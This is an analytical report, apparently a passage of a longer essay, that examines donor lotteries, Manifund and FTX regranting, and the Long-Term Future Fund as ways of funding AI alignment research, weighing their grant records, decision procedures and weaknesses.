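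Large pots also depend on one rich backer. When Giving What We Can (2022) opened its lottery, a commenter noted that Shulman had backed the 2019–20 draws from discretionary funds he held at CEA, and guessed that the money came from a $5 million Open Philanthropy grant. The largest pots were $2 million, in January 2022 and January 2023. The lottery's backer then withdrew, for reasons that Giving What We Can (2023) described as unrelated to the lottery, and the next pot was $100,000.

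### What the winners funded

Giving What We Can's *Donor Lottery* page lists 16 draws between January 2018 and January 2025, with pots totaling $7.4 million. Donors won $4.7 million of this, and the backstop presumably won the rest. The table shows some of the draws, including the first, and what the winners are known to have done with the money.

| Draw | Pot | Winner | Known grants |
|---|---|---|---|
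| January 2017 | $45,650 | Tim Telleen-Lawton | about $25,000 to a Czech effective altruism group, $23,500 to a pandemic forecasting project |
| January 2018 | $100,000 | Adam Gleave | $70,000 for research on feeding people after disasters, the rest to three other groups |
| January 2019 | $500,000 | Ross Rheingans-Yoo | $165,000 for alternatives to meat, about $200,000 for work on the Covid-19 pandemic |
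| January 2020 | $500,000 | Beth Barnes | about $40,000 for AI safety research |
| January 2022 | $2 million and $500,000 | two donors | not known |
| January 2025 | $200,000 | anonymous | not known |

Telleen-Lawton first planned to give the Czech Association for Effective Altruism $21,000 to hire one full-time person for a year. He had seen its volunteers organise two workshops near Prague and thought that only a lack of money kept them from hiring. He ended up giving them a little more, and estimated that without the grant they would have needed at least eight more months to hire staff. The group later helped run a summer school on AI alignment and a research programme on AI safety, so his grant probably helped the field indirectly. He put the rest of the money into the forecasting project in 2020, over three years after the draw.

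His experience partly supports the theory. He would have spent a couple of hours on a $5,000 gift, choosing among organisations he already knew, but with $45,650 he looked for projects that his money would change. He thought that living among effective altruists in the San Francisco Bay Area had made such projects much easier to find. A winner without those connections might have been less successful.

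Gleave's largest grant, $70,000, went to the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which said it still had considerable room for more funding (ALLFED, 2018). In November 2025 ALLFED was doing policy work with governments in several countries, but it had cut back sharply because most funders of work on global catastrophes had moved their money to AI. Gleave divided the remaining $30,000 among three groups, including AI Impacts, which studies how AI is likely to develop. He later joined the committee of the Long-Term Future Fund, so the lottery may also have helped train him as a grantmaker.

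Rheingans-Yoo, a trader in Hong Kong, won the $500,000 pot in January 2019. He wrote in *2018-19 Donor Lottery Report, pt. 1* (2020) that he had expected to focus on the far future, which includes AI risk, or on building up the effective altruism movement. He found that large donors already knew more about the far future than he was likely to learn without dedicated work. He considered giving the money to the Long-Term Future Fund, but also found its grants hard to judge. He chose animal welfare, where he thought he could add something, and later the pandemic. Almost two years after the draw, he had still not allocated about $134,000.

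A careful donor with half a million dollars and a year to think decided that he could not judge alignment research well enough to fund it. A lottery gives its winner a reason to investigate, but that may not be enough to make the winner a good judge of alignment research.

Only one of the known grants clearly paid for alignment research. Barnes, who later founded the AI evaluation organisation METR, recommended €34,000 to employ Adam Shimi for a year to continue his AI safety research. Nobody seems to have published an assessment of what that year achieved. The grant was about 7 percent of the roughly $555,000 that these four winners are known to have given by the end of 2020. None of the four is known to have given to an expert fund, as the critic of EA Funds had feared, though four people are too few to prove much.

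The two winners of January 2022 controlled $2.5 million, according to the forum's encyclopedia entry *Donor lotteries*, far more than all the earlier winners combined. Their grants do not seem to be public, so the theory cannot be tested against published records for most of the money won in these lotteries.

Giving What We Can's *GWWC is retiring 10 initiatives* (2025) announced that the organisation would end its lottery as part of a plan to concentrate on pledges. Giving What We Can offered its software to any successor and held early talks with EA Funds and CEA. Asked in December 2025 about that year's lottery, Buonanno said that Giving What We Can was not running one but that people could organise their own, as they had the first time. No organisation seems to have restarted a regular public lottery in 2026. Restarting one would take little work, at least on a small scale, since Christiano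 spent three or four hours on the first lottery and no backstop is needed when the pot is the sum of the gifts.

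## What happens when individuals get budgets to grant alone?

In regranting, organisers choose people for what they know, usually ten or more at once, and give each a budget. Each regrantor decides alone which grants to make, subject only to a check by the organiser. In a donor lottery, one person also decides alone but is chosen by chance.

### How a regrantor gets and spends a budget

When Manifund started its programme in 2023, donors could name the regrantors they wanted to support. An anonymous donor who put up $1.5 million nominated the regrantors who got budgets of $400,000 each, and Manifund's staff chose those who got $50,000. Regrantors look for projects through their own contacts or among the proposals on Manifund's website, then publish the amount of each grant and their reasons for it. Manifund releases the money after checking that the grant is legal and fits its charitable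 mission. Under its rules, Manifund may veto any grant for any reason, but promises to defer strongly to the regrantors.

Manifund (2026) looks for regrantors with "taste, dealflow, and hustle", meaning people who judge projects well, come across many of them, and have the energy to pursue them. It hopes each will spend at least five hours a month on the job.

Regrantors who make good grants can get more money. Manifund (2025) compares this to a prediction market, where good forecasters gain influence over time, though forecasters usually find out soon whether they were right. Lajara describes a group of donors who preferred Manifund's regrantors to funds run by committees and planned to choose a regrantor every three or four months based on recent grants and track record. In that time, donors can usually see only whether a grant looks promising.

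### Knowledge that is hard to explain to a committee

The main argument for regranting is that people can act on what they know without convincing a committee. Richardson (2025), in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, gives the example of Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who had mentored Jesse Hoogland, the founder of Timaeus, in the MATS training programme. An outside donor could have found out that Hubinger was an expert, but not which of his former students was ready to lead a project. By giving Hubinger a budget, the donor could rely on his knowledge of those students.

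Regranting also suits projects that divide opinion. A committee that averages scores tends to pass over them, but a regrantor who thinks such a project is excellent can fund it alone. If she is wrong, though, there are no colleagues whose lower scores could stop the grant. A commenter on Manifund's launch post, who had worked with the Long-Term Future Fund, liked that fund's practice of averaging votes and thought he made his best grants as part of a team.

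Publishing their reasons lets regrantors learn from each other, but it also makes it harder to tell how many of them judged a project independently. Richardson counts support from several regrantors in Timaeus's favour because it suggests that several experts thought Timaeus worth funding. However, according to Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting*, two of the three regrantors other than Hubinger gave money because Hubinger had funded and endorsed it. Their support was therefore weaker evidence than two separate evaluations would have been.

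### The FTX Future Fund's experiment

The FTX Future Fund ran the first large regranting programme for this field. According to *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022), the fund invited 21 people to make grants over about six months and soon expanded the group to more than 100. Regrantors could act quickly. One read a law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and offered to pay him to work on biosecurity. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, in time for him to turn down a law firm.

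The table compares this programme, as of June 2022, with Manifund's.

| | FTX Future Fund, 2022 | Manifund, 2023 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | more than 100 | 22 |
| Money granted | $31M in about four months | $5.1M in three years |
| Grants | 168 | 331 |
| Average grant | about $185,000 | about $15,000 |
| Regrantors' names | secret | public |
| Pay for regrantors | based on volume and quality of grants | none at launch |

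In its June assessment, FTX Future Fund (2022) was more excited about regranting than about anything else it had tried. Its staff thought they would not have heard of most of the projects without the regrantors. Regranting also took less than half as much staff time per dollar as an open call for applications, not counting the regrantors' own time.

Less encouragingly, more than half of the regrantors had made no grants. Eleven grants of at least $500,000 accounted for $23 million of the $31 million, while the 110 grants under $50,000 came to only $2 million. Staff would probably have been happy to make about 80 percent of the grants, by value, without deferring to the regrantors. That makes wasteful grants less likely, but it also suggests that regrantors were useful mainly for finding projects, not for judging them differently. Regrantors' pay may have encouraged them to choose projects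 they thought staff would like, because it depended partly on whether the fund itself later supported the same projects.

If finding projects was the main benefit, people might not have needed budgets. The fund could have tested this, because it had also appointed more than 50 "grant recommenders", who could suggest grants but had no money to grant, and had partly randomised who got which role. Comparing the two groups' grants a few years later would have provided better evidence on regranting than anything now available. But FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind the fund, went bankrupt in November 2022, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

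### Manifund's grants since 2023

Manifund took up the idea the next year with much less money. Its regrantors had made 331 grants to 201 projects by mid-2026, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. In the 2025 cycle, which ran from April 2025 to June 2026, they made 146 grants and spent $2.0 million of their $2.1 million, so unspent money was no longer much of a problem.

Many grants in that cycle were tiny, such as $600 to present a poster at a conference in Tokyo. Ten grants of $50,000 or more made up about 42 percent of the money. The largest recipient was Forethought, which researches how to handle the arrival of very advanced AI and got $365,000 from five regrantors. Regrantors also paid for a musical about AI safety, a progress studies channel on YouTube and work on organ donation, so the programme's total overstates what it has spent on alignment research.

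Regrantors may know why a project lacks money, which helps them avoid adverse selection. Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, gave $60,000 to a fellowship for people who write about AI. He explained that funders had overlooked it, so its lack of money was not a bad sign. An outside donor would have had trouble finding this out.

For its 2026 appeal, Manifund asked the AI model Claude to rank all its past grants, then presented Claude's top five and its eighth choice as the programme's biggest successes (Manifund, 2026). Several led to work that other people use. In 2023, the software project Neuronpedia got its first funding, $2,500, and the researcher Joseph Bloom got $25,000. They later worked together on tools for studying the inner workings of AI models, and researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have used Neuronpedia's software. A $190,000 grant paid for 3,600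 questions that researchers use to test whether they have removed dangerous knowledge from a model.

### What was the Timaeus grant worth?

The appeal listed the $143,000 grant to Timaeus first. Four regrantors made that grant in August 2023, when Timaeus was only a plan for six months of research on how structure forms inside AI models as they train. SFF added $455,000 that autumn. Coefficient Giving made two grants in 2025, and Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists one of them at $1,557,000. Resolution, which Timaeus had joined, received its $160 million in 2026.

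Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) works out what the early donors would have earned if Timaeus had been a company. It credits Timaeus with 20 percent of Resolution's grant, although about half of Resolution's founding team seems to have come from Timaeus. It also assumes that Timaeus sold the same fraction of itself every year, so that its price rose in line with the money it raised:

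20% × $160 million = $32 million

$32 million / $599,700 raised in 2023 ≈ 53

$143,000 × 53 ≈ $7.6 million

That is more than the $5.2 million budget for all of Manifund's regranting so far, so Manifund argues that this grant alone made the programme worthwhile.

The result is sensitive to how much of the grant is counted. Only $108 million of the $160 million is certain, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, and the rest depends on hiring and on how much computing power the group needs. The calculation also ignores dilution, which shrinks earlier investors' share of a company when it sells new shares. If Timaeus had sold 20 percent of itself each year, its 2023 investors would have kept 51 percent of their original share after the next three rounds.

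| Version of the calculation | Return | Value of the $143,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund's | 53x | $7.6M |
| Counting only the $108M | 36x | $5.2M |
| Allowing for dilution | 27x | $3.9M |
| Both changes | 18x | $2.6M |

With either change, the grant no longer clearly pays for the whole programme. Most investors would still be delighted with an 18-fold return in three years. Crediting Timaeus with half of Resolution's grant would multiply every figure in the table by 2.5.

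A bigger problem is that the calculation measures money raised, which for a charity is a cost. A startup's investors can sell their shares, but Coefficient will spend the $160 million in the hope of useful research. If the research fails, the early grant will have helped cause a very expensive mistake, and the calculation would still show a 53-fold return. The field also has far more money than it used to. Coefficient's commitments to technical AI safety, security and training rose from $168 million in 2024 to an expected $1 billion or more in 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). An organisation that kept the same share of this money would have raised about six times as much in 2026 as in 2024.

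The calculation also doesn't show that regranting works better than other mechanisms. SFF, which chooses its grants differently, gave Timaeus more than three times as much in the same year. By the same arithmetic, SFF's stake would be worth about $24 million.

The regrantors paid before other funders did. Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have got its other funding anyway, in which case the grant mostly helped by letting the team start several months earlier. Hoogland confirmed that the money let his team start sooner. He was also "pretty sure" that the regrantors' public support played a significant role in winning later grants, including SFF's. If he is right, the grant achieved more than an early start, but he may not be a neutral judge because his team received the money.

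Manifund also picked this example after seeing how its grants had turned out. Any programme that has funded 201 projects can probably point to one that did very well. Manifund answers that one success can make up for any number of failures when outcomes are heavy-tailed. But the case for the programme then depends on a single project and a guess about how much of Resolution to credit to it.

### Grants that fitted the programme badly

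Richardson also reviewed three grants he thought were poor uses of regranting. They totaled $550,000, over a tenth of what regrantors had given by mid-2026.

The first was a $200,000 grant from Leopold Aschenbrenner to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, to try out a new benchmark. Epoch already had large funders, and the proposal was confidential, so other donors could learn little from it. Richardson also feared that such benchmarks help companies train more capable models. Aschenbrenner replied that Epoch had no other funding for this project.

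The second was a $250,000 grant from Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, to a publication the centre was starting. Richardson thought donors who liked the centre's work could have given to it directly. Hendrycks objected that the publication was only two weeks old, and that his earlier grant for the test questions, which had similar features, would have been a fairer example. Manifund now counts that earlier grant among its greatest successes.

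Adam Gleave, who won the donor lottery in January 2018, made the third grant. He gave $100,000 to SaferAI, which studies how companies manage AI risks. Richardson worried that its leaders were too inexperienced for how fast it was growing. Gleave stood by his decision, saying that SaferAI was one of very few policy groups with any influence in the European Union and that it could not take money from Open Philanthropy.

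Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, noticed a pattern in these cases of very busy regrantors making solo grants of at least $100,000 to organisations that already had plenty of money. He thought other funders could have made these grants just as well, not that the grants were bad. Grantmakers rarely publish criticism like this, and it is useful. But the review covers grants that suited the programme badly, and Manifund doesn't seem to have published a similar review of projects that failed.

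### When a single enthusiast is enough

The Epoch grant also raises the problem of projects that might do harm. If any regrantor can fund such a project alone, whoever likes it most decides whether it gets funded. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that this leads to too many harmful projects even if everyone means well and nobody is biased.

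Suppose a project would do more harm than good, and each regrantor has a 5 percent chance, independently of the others, of mistaking it for a good one and funding it. The chance that at least one of n regrantors does so is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

| People who can fund the project alone | Chance that someone does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 13 (Manifund in 2025) | 49% |
| 35 (Manifund's larger plan for 2026) | 83% |
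| 100 (FTX Future Fund) | 99% |

If the 13 regrantors had to vote instead, the chance of a majority making the same mistake would be about one in a million. Condorcet's theorem works because a group's typical judgment improves as the group grows, even though its most optimistic judgment gets worse.

One remedy is for each person to demand stronger evidence when more people could act. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, projects' true values are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and so are people's errors in judging them. If only one person could fund a project, she should do so if her estimate is above zero. If four people could each fund it, each should require an estimate of at least 1. Few regrantors could put numbers on this, but they can ask themselves why nobody else has funded a project. The group could also share information before anyone acts, hold a vote,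 or let one person decide.

Regranting programmes use a version of the last remedy, because the organiser can block grants. If a reviewer at Manifund caught four out of five harmful projects, the 49 percent would fall to about 10 percent. The FTX Future Fund checked grants for possible harm and found few it considered harmful, though it admitted that it might have blocked some good ones out of caution. This check helps less when the reviewer shares the regrantors' blind spots. It also concentrates power again, since a few staff members make the final decision.

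Giving more people a veto would cause the opposite problem. If a good project needs approval from 13 people, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly rejecting it, the chance that at least one of them blocks it is again 49 percent.

The best defence of regranting uses the same arithmetic. If each of 13 regrantors has a 5 percent chance of recognising an excellent project that everyone else has missed, the chance that someone funds it is also 49 percent. The case for letting individuals grant alone depends on whether the field loses more from missed projects or from harmful ones. When a bad grant only wastes $15,000, it makes sense to give many people budgets. A second opinion makes more sense for work that might make AI systems more capable or set off a political backlash.

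Bostrom and colleagues also consider the objection that mavericks have often turned out to be right, as when Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, but accept that the curse can do some good where people are otherwise too reluctant to act alone. This may be true of alignment funding if researchers mostly propose what the few large funders are known to like.

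Regrantors can also hesitate too much. Chen remembered a "regrantor game of chicken" over Timaeus and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. Everyone thought both were obviously good, but each regrantor hoped that someone else would pay. This free-rider problem among altruists should be worst for projects that many people like, because a regrantor who likes an unpopular project knows that nobody else will fund it. Regranting may therefore fund widely liked projects more slowly than disputed ones.

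### Part-time regrantors and full-time grantmakers

Manifund's first reason for using regrantors, who have other jobs, is speed. It can get money to a recipient less than a week after a regrantor recommends a grant. In 2025 it said that larger funders, by contrast, mostly waited for applications and moved slowly. That advantage has since shrunk. A typical grant at Coefficient now needs the approval of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient approved $10 million for a new institute 12 days after the first conversation, and Resolution's $160 million took six weeks.

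Part-time regrantors still have an advantage with small grants. Longview rarely considers grants below $200,000, while the average Manifund grant is about $15,000. Coefficient expects to keep turning down good proposals to concentrate on its most important ones. Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional's last $100,000, because everyone knows of a few excellent opportunities and then starts to run out. This seems plausible, though Manifund offers examples rather than measurements.

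Regrantors' reach depends on whom the organiser knows. Commenters complained that nearly all of the 2023 group came from the San Francisco Bay Area, and Manifund's staff agreed this was a weakness. One regrantor replied that living in Latin America had basically no effect on what he funded. Manifund has listed 34 people it would like as regrantors in 2026. Only one is under the heading "People with interesting networks", and he is a student on leave to work at a Bay Area research centre.

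Diligence is harder to compare because nobody has reported how long regrantors actually spent on each grant. At five hours a month, each of the 13 regrantors in the 2025 cycle would have had 75 hours for about 11 grants, or just under seven hours per grant. That is a lot of time for a $15,000 grant, and it means regranting uses a lot of expert time per dollar. On these figures, a regrantor gives away about $2,000 an hour, while a new grantmaker at Coefficient who moves $30 million in a year gives away about $15,000 an hour. Manifund thinks it is still easier to find more regrantors than to hire and manage more professionals, since an expert can regrant without leaving her job.

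Full-time grantmakers have more time to call an applicant's former colleagues, compare many similar proposals and follow a project for years. The commenter who preferred teams suggested a compromise in which one full-time researcher would gather information about applicants for all the regrantors. Manifund was open to this in 2023. It would save 13 people from making the same phone calls, but the researcher's mistakes would be passed on to all of them.

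The biggest difference is scale. Coefficient committed $352 million to AI safety in August 2026. Its average daily commitment that month was more than twice what Manifund's regrantors had given in three years.

### Regrantors who spend their own money

For 2026, Manifund wants to raise at least $2 million for regranting, enough for a programme about the size of the last one. With $5 million, it would give budgets of $200,000 each to 15 people with good records and $50,000 each to 20 more, and have about $1 million left. It asks donors to add 5 percent for its own costs.

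Manifund is also inviting people with at least $50,000 to give to become regrantors with their own money. Many of its best regrantors have worked at AI companies, and some can now afford to fund their own grants. Manifund offers to handle the contracts and payments, which is useful to people with donor-advised funds because most such funds can give only to established charities, not to students or independent researchers. Manifund can also invest in companies or lend to them, and it returns any proceeds to the regrantor's account for new grants.

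Manifund started with a different mechanism, in which donors who knew little about alignment gave their money to people who knew more. Self-funded regrantors each rely on their own judgment, and they mainly share paperwork, proposals and published reasons for their grants. Those reasons could still be valuable to other donors, especially if many Anthropic employees take part. But the size of each budget now depends on how much money the regrantor has made, and Manifund can't move it to a better judge if the grants turn out badly.

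## How do delegated pooled funds decide, and how well have they done?

Donors to a delegated pooled fund let the fund find projects, judge proposals and set the size of each grant. They may not learn who got the money, because some recipients ask for privacy. They still choose which fund to give to, and they can stop giving.

EA Funds argues that most donors gain by giving through a fund, because a fund hears about small projects that an individual would never come across, compares each with many others, and handles payments more cheaply than donors could separately. EA Funds accepts that a few well-connected donors might do better alone.

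Donors can stop giving to a fund, but this gives them only weak control over it. They can't take back what they have already given, and in alignment research they may need years to find out whether they should have stopped. Checking a fund's results is also a public good, so each donor has a reason to leave it to the others.

### How the Long-Term Future Fund chose its grants

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million between 2017 and August 2026, when its managers announced that it would close. It mostly gave small grants to individuals and new projects. Outsiders know more about its decisions than about those of most other pooled funds in the field.

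At the Long-Term Future Fund, each application went to one manager, the principal investigator, who scored it from −5 to +5 after weighing its benefits, drawbacks and cost. Other managers could add their own scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average was above a threshold. According to the fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, the threshold had ranged from 2.0 to 2.5 but was 2.9 in August 2023, when money was short.

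A fund would support its best proposals anyway, so an extra donation goes to those just below the current funding threshold. A donor who judges the fund by its most famous grants will therefore expect too much from her own gift. The LTFF illustrated this with fictional grants based on real applications. With $1 million to spend over six months, it might give a machine-learning researcher $120,000 to develop a new way of interpreting AI models. With $5 million, it might also spend $15,000 on translating a series of blog posts into Spanish, and with $7.5 million, $10,000 on a project management workshop.

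Managers scored an application precisely only when it was close to the threshold. This saved time, but the scores are a poor record of which grants the managers expected to be exceptional.

### The fund's growth and decline

*April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers the LTFF's busiest period, from January 2022 to April 2023. The fund recommended $13.0 million and paid 327 grants. It approved 50 percent of the applications it assessed in full, or 37.4 percent if the count includes those it rejected at first glance. Its median response time was 29 days.

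The table compares this period with others. Its acceptance rates include applications rejected at first glance.

| Period | Applications per month | Grants | Money | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18 | 34 | $1.3M | 16% |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 69 in 2022, 90 in 2023 | 327 | $13.0M | 37% |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 75 | 141 | $6.3M | 19% |
| 2025 | not known | 20 | $1.2M | not known |

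The acceptance rate was high in 2022 partly because the field had so much money before FTX went bankrupt that November. The LTFF then raised its funding threshold, and its managers calculated that 28 percent of the grants they had made earlier that year would not have met it.

Several grants from this period helped start projects and careers that later became important. The LTFF gave $316,000 to the MATS training programme and $200,000 to the founders of the forecasting site Manifold Markets, one of whom, Austin Chen, later co-founded Manifund. In February 2023 it approved $50,000 for Joseph Bloom, whose research on the inner workings of AI models Manifund now lists among its own regrantors' successes. Bloom's work could therefore be credited to both the LTFF and Manifund's regranting, so adding up their successes would count him twice.

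### What became of the grants

The most systematic outside check covers an earlier period. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, looked into the grants from two rounds, in November 2018 and April 2019, after the recipients had had at least two years to produce something. He searched Google and two online forums for each recipient, mostly without contacting anyone, and compared what he found with what one might have expected. He left out five grants worth $195,000 because of possible conflicts of interest. These are his results for the other 23:

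| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere described this as a success rate of 30 to 40 percent and found it intuitively disappointing, though he added that it might reflect the right amount of risk. The success rate in his table is somewhat higher. Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48 percent, did at least as well as expected, and they received 41 percent of the money. If all six grants with unknown outcomes also succeeded, 74 percent of the grants would have succeeded. Some of the six probably did, because when he followed up on a few recipients with no visible results, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find.

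The categories compare each grant with expectations, so they don't show how much good it did. A $20,000 grant that slightly beat modest expectations counts the same as one that changed the field. If a few grants produce most of the benefit, a fund with 3 successes out of 23 grants could do far more good than one with 20.

One of the two assessments that Sempere published covers the fund's $39,000 grant to Robert Miles for videos about AI alignment. Miles's average views per video then rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, at a cost to the fund of roughly seven cents per view. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but he couldn't tell whether the videos had led anyone to become a researcher or donor. He kept most of his other assessments private because a mistaken one could hurt the person concerned, so outsiders can't check his ratings. He also found that people who had already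 done similar work did much better. That finding can help a fund choose whom to support, but following it strictly would exclude newcomers, whom the LTFF especially wanted to support.

Experts may disagree even about a grant that produced well-known work. The LTFF paid Logan Smith $40,000 every six months for two years, and he and his colleagues published a method for finding understandable concepts inside language models. Anthropic published similar work at about the same time. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues counted the two efforts together among the most meaningful advances of 2023 in their report *May 2023 to March 2024* (2024). A senior researcher who read a draft of the report objected that Anthropic's version was much more valuable because only its evidence was strong enough for others to build on. Linchuan Zhang, the report's main author, found this plausible but said he lacked the technical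 knowledge to judge.

The LTFF's failures are easier to recognise. *Review of past grants*, a 2024 forum post, described a $100,000 grant for a video game about why AI systems might resist being switched off. Two years later there was no sign of the game. The manager who evaluated the proposal agreed that the grant looked bad in retrospect and said he would probably not make it again. But he argued that most early projects of this kind fail, and told donors not to expect anyone who funds work on the long-term future to be as rigorous as GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities. Another manager said that paying in stages might have helped, but that agreeing on the stages could double the time an evaluation takes.

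Giving What We Can spent about ten researcher-days on each organisation it reviewed for *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023), including the LTFF. It concluded that the LTFF had good applicants and a sound basic process, but needed to record its reasoning better and answer faster. It recommended both the LTFF and a fund run by Longview, partly because it knew of no clearly better option, which is a fairly low standard. It found no clear reason to prefer either fund and planned to split its own new fund equally between them. The review focused on how the LTFF made decisions, so it adds little to Sempere's evidence on what the grants achieved.

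### Too few people to read the proposals

The LTFF replied slowly because applications rose from 211 in 2020 to 878 in the year to March 2023, and its managers all had other commitments. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, written as she stepped down as chair, Bergal (2023) said that managers usually worked three to ten hours a week each on the fund. The nine managers in mid-2023, including guests, therefore had between 117 and 390 hours a month for about 90 applications, or 1.3 to 4.3 hours for each application. Manifund's regrantors would have had nearly seven hours per grant, though that includes the time they spent on projects they turned down.

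Some applicants waited a very long time. The mean response time over the fund's history was 54 days, far above the recent median of 29. A researcher with a job offer that expires in two weeks can't wait that long. Bergal accepted a fair share of the blame because she had replaced three fixed rounds a year with rolling applications. She believed this change had brought in better proposals but made the part-time managers' work much harder to plan.

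Hiring more managers was difficult because most people who could judge technical alignment research preferred to do the research. Bergal was not sure they were wrong, and thought this had made her a less persuasive recruiter. The head of EA Funds (2023) also expected trouble replacing her. Wealthy individuals also have trouble finding evaluators. Oliver Habryka, a long-serving LTFF manager, argues in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that foundations rarely attract excellent evaluators because the best people don't want to assess grants for one particular philanthropist. He was promoting his own alternative, but Manifund's figures support his concern. If all thirteen funders in Manifund's table gave what they are expected to give in 2026, their roughly 140 staff would have to move an average of about $13 million each.

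Caleb Parikh, the last head of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), doubts that a shortage of evaluators' time is the main obstacle to spending billions of dollars well. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, he argues that the field more urgently needs people who notice important ideas that others underrate. He thinks full-time grantmakers are badly placed to do this because they spend little time building organisations or doing technical work. The LTFF therefore relied on people who mostly did such work and made grants on the side.

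A former manager who commented on Bergal's post thought the opposite, that the fund should hire people with more time and less expertise. She saw a risk in giving busy part-timers a lot of power with little training or support. EA Funds has since chosen full-time staff for the LTFF's successor. Full-time staff should answer applicants faster, but nobody has compared the quality of the research that full-time and part-time grantmakers choose.

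### Does averaging sink unusual proposals?

Averaging scores can lead a fund to reject a proposal that only one evaluator recognises as excellent. Under the LTFF's rules, a proposal with scores of 5, 1 and 1 would fail at a threshold of 2.5.

The managers knew about this problem. Zhang and colleagues explain that the managers leaned towards funding a project when one of them was very excited and the others were neutral, because they thought such projects were more likely to be great successes than those everyone mildly liked. Zhang and colleagues cite a $99,330 grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development, which maintains websites for people new to AI safety. The principal investigator strongly supported it, but two others who examined it closely weren't convinced it was good enough. Some managers worried that the websites would give newcomers a poor first impression of the field. The proposal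 went to a vote and passed.

Giving enthusiasts more weight brings back some of the danger of regranting, where one person's mistake can fund a harmful project. Negative scores offer some protection, since a proposal with scores of 5, 3 and −3 averages only 1.7. But when people asked the LTFF's managers for assurances that it would not fund harmful work, they said they could not give strong ones.

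In practice, the fund seldom averaged many opinions. By 2023, most applications got one manager's review and a second look from the chair. Bergal said the fund's culture had changed from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine", and mentioned turning the fund into a group of independent regrantors as a possible reform. Relying on one main reviewer made unusual proposals less likely to suffer from averaging, but their fate depended heavily on which manager received them. Studies of peer review suggest that one or two reviewers' opinions are mostly noise.

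When several managers do score a proposal, they may not do so independently. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, where some LTFF managers plan to continue, uses nearly the same procedure as the LTFF. According to *Our grantmaking process*, it invites the other managers to read the principal investigator's assessment before they score. This saves work, but if the principal investigator has misunderstood the proposal, the others may repeat the mistake.

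### Shared blind spots

A small team of people with similar backgrounds will probably share some errors that no scoring rule can remove. The former manager had become sceptical of a system that moved money mainly within existing social circles, where conflicts of interest are also common. The LTFF was also not very independent of the field's largest funder, Open Philanthropy, which provided about 45 percent of its money in 2022 and also employed Bergal. In August 2023 the two organisations began to separate deliberately, partly to bring in more diverse views. To ease the change, Open Philanthropy added two dollars to every dollar from other donors until it had given $3.5 million, so for a while small donors also decided where some of Open Philanthropy's money went.

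A campaigner for AI regulation complained in 2025 that researchers dominate the field's grantmaking teams. He counted about four academic-style thinkers for every political advocate, and argued that such teams feel more comfortable funding papers than lobbying. He also found almost nobody on the teams with experience at a conventional foundation. He urged funders to publish their criteria with points for each, as many government programmes do. He had run an advocacy group that depended on such funders, so he had a stake in how they made grants.

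His complaint is more convincing for policy work than for alignment research, which researchers are presumably best able to judge. Written criteria would make decisions easier to check, but in alignment they might mostly reward credentials and publications, because nobody knows how to score a promising idea. The more serious worry for alignment is that evaluators from one or two schools of thought will overlook work from other schools.

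The LTFF's best reply is that its managers sometimes funded research they didn't believe in. Habryka strongly disagreed with the direction of most of Alexander Turner's alignment research, yet considered the fund's repeated grants to him among its best in recent years. Turner had produced more insight than Habryka expected from an approach he thought would fail, and Habryka especially wanted to reward work that showed him to be at least partly wrong. Habryka also supported the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, although he knew little about her very technical work and relied largely on other people's opinions of it. When a manager relies on others in this way, donors are also trusting people they usually have no way of identifying.

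### Fewer reports for donors

The LTFF once published long explanations of its grants, but Bergal stopped requiring them when applications piled up, and also let recipients ask for privacy. She thought the fund would achieve more by making good grants than by informing the public, and that some good applicants would not have applied without the option of privacy. In the period to April 2023, 52 recipients, who received $1.41 million in total, asked for no public report. In the next eleven months, 38 recipients asked for either anonymity or no report, equal to more than a quarter of the number of grants paid. The fund does not seem to have published a payout report for any later period.

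Donors' only control was to leave a bad fund, and this saving made a bad fund harder to recognise. A commenter on *Review of past grants* suggested spending 2 percent of the money on outside evaluation. For a fund that gives away $1 million a year, that is $60,000 over three years, enough to pay a competent person for several months. The manager who had evaluated the video game proposal said better public reviews of past grants would be among his top priorities if he had more time.

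### When the team leaves

The LTFF's managers closed it in 2026 because they wanted to do other things. Parikh also disliked the legal limits of working inside the Centre for Effective Altruism. The grants that excited him most, such as those to individuals, companies and work close to politics, often created the most legal risk for the centre. He noticed himself adjusting which grants he would consider.

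He chose not to pass the fund's name to a new team because he thought its record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people, and that donors had trusted those people with their money. The managers therefore planned to distribute about $2.8 million of the remaining balance themselves, largely through Lightcone Commons, and to give about $0.9 million to the new Transformative AI Fund.

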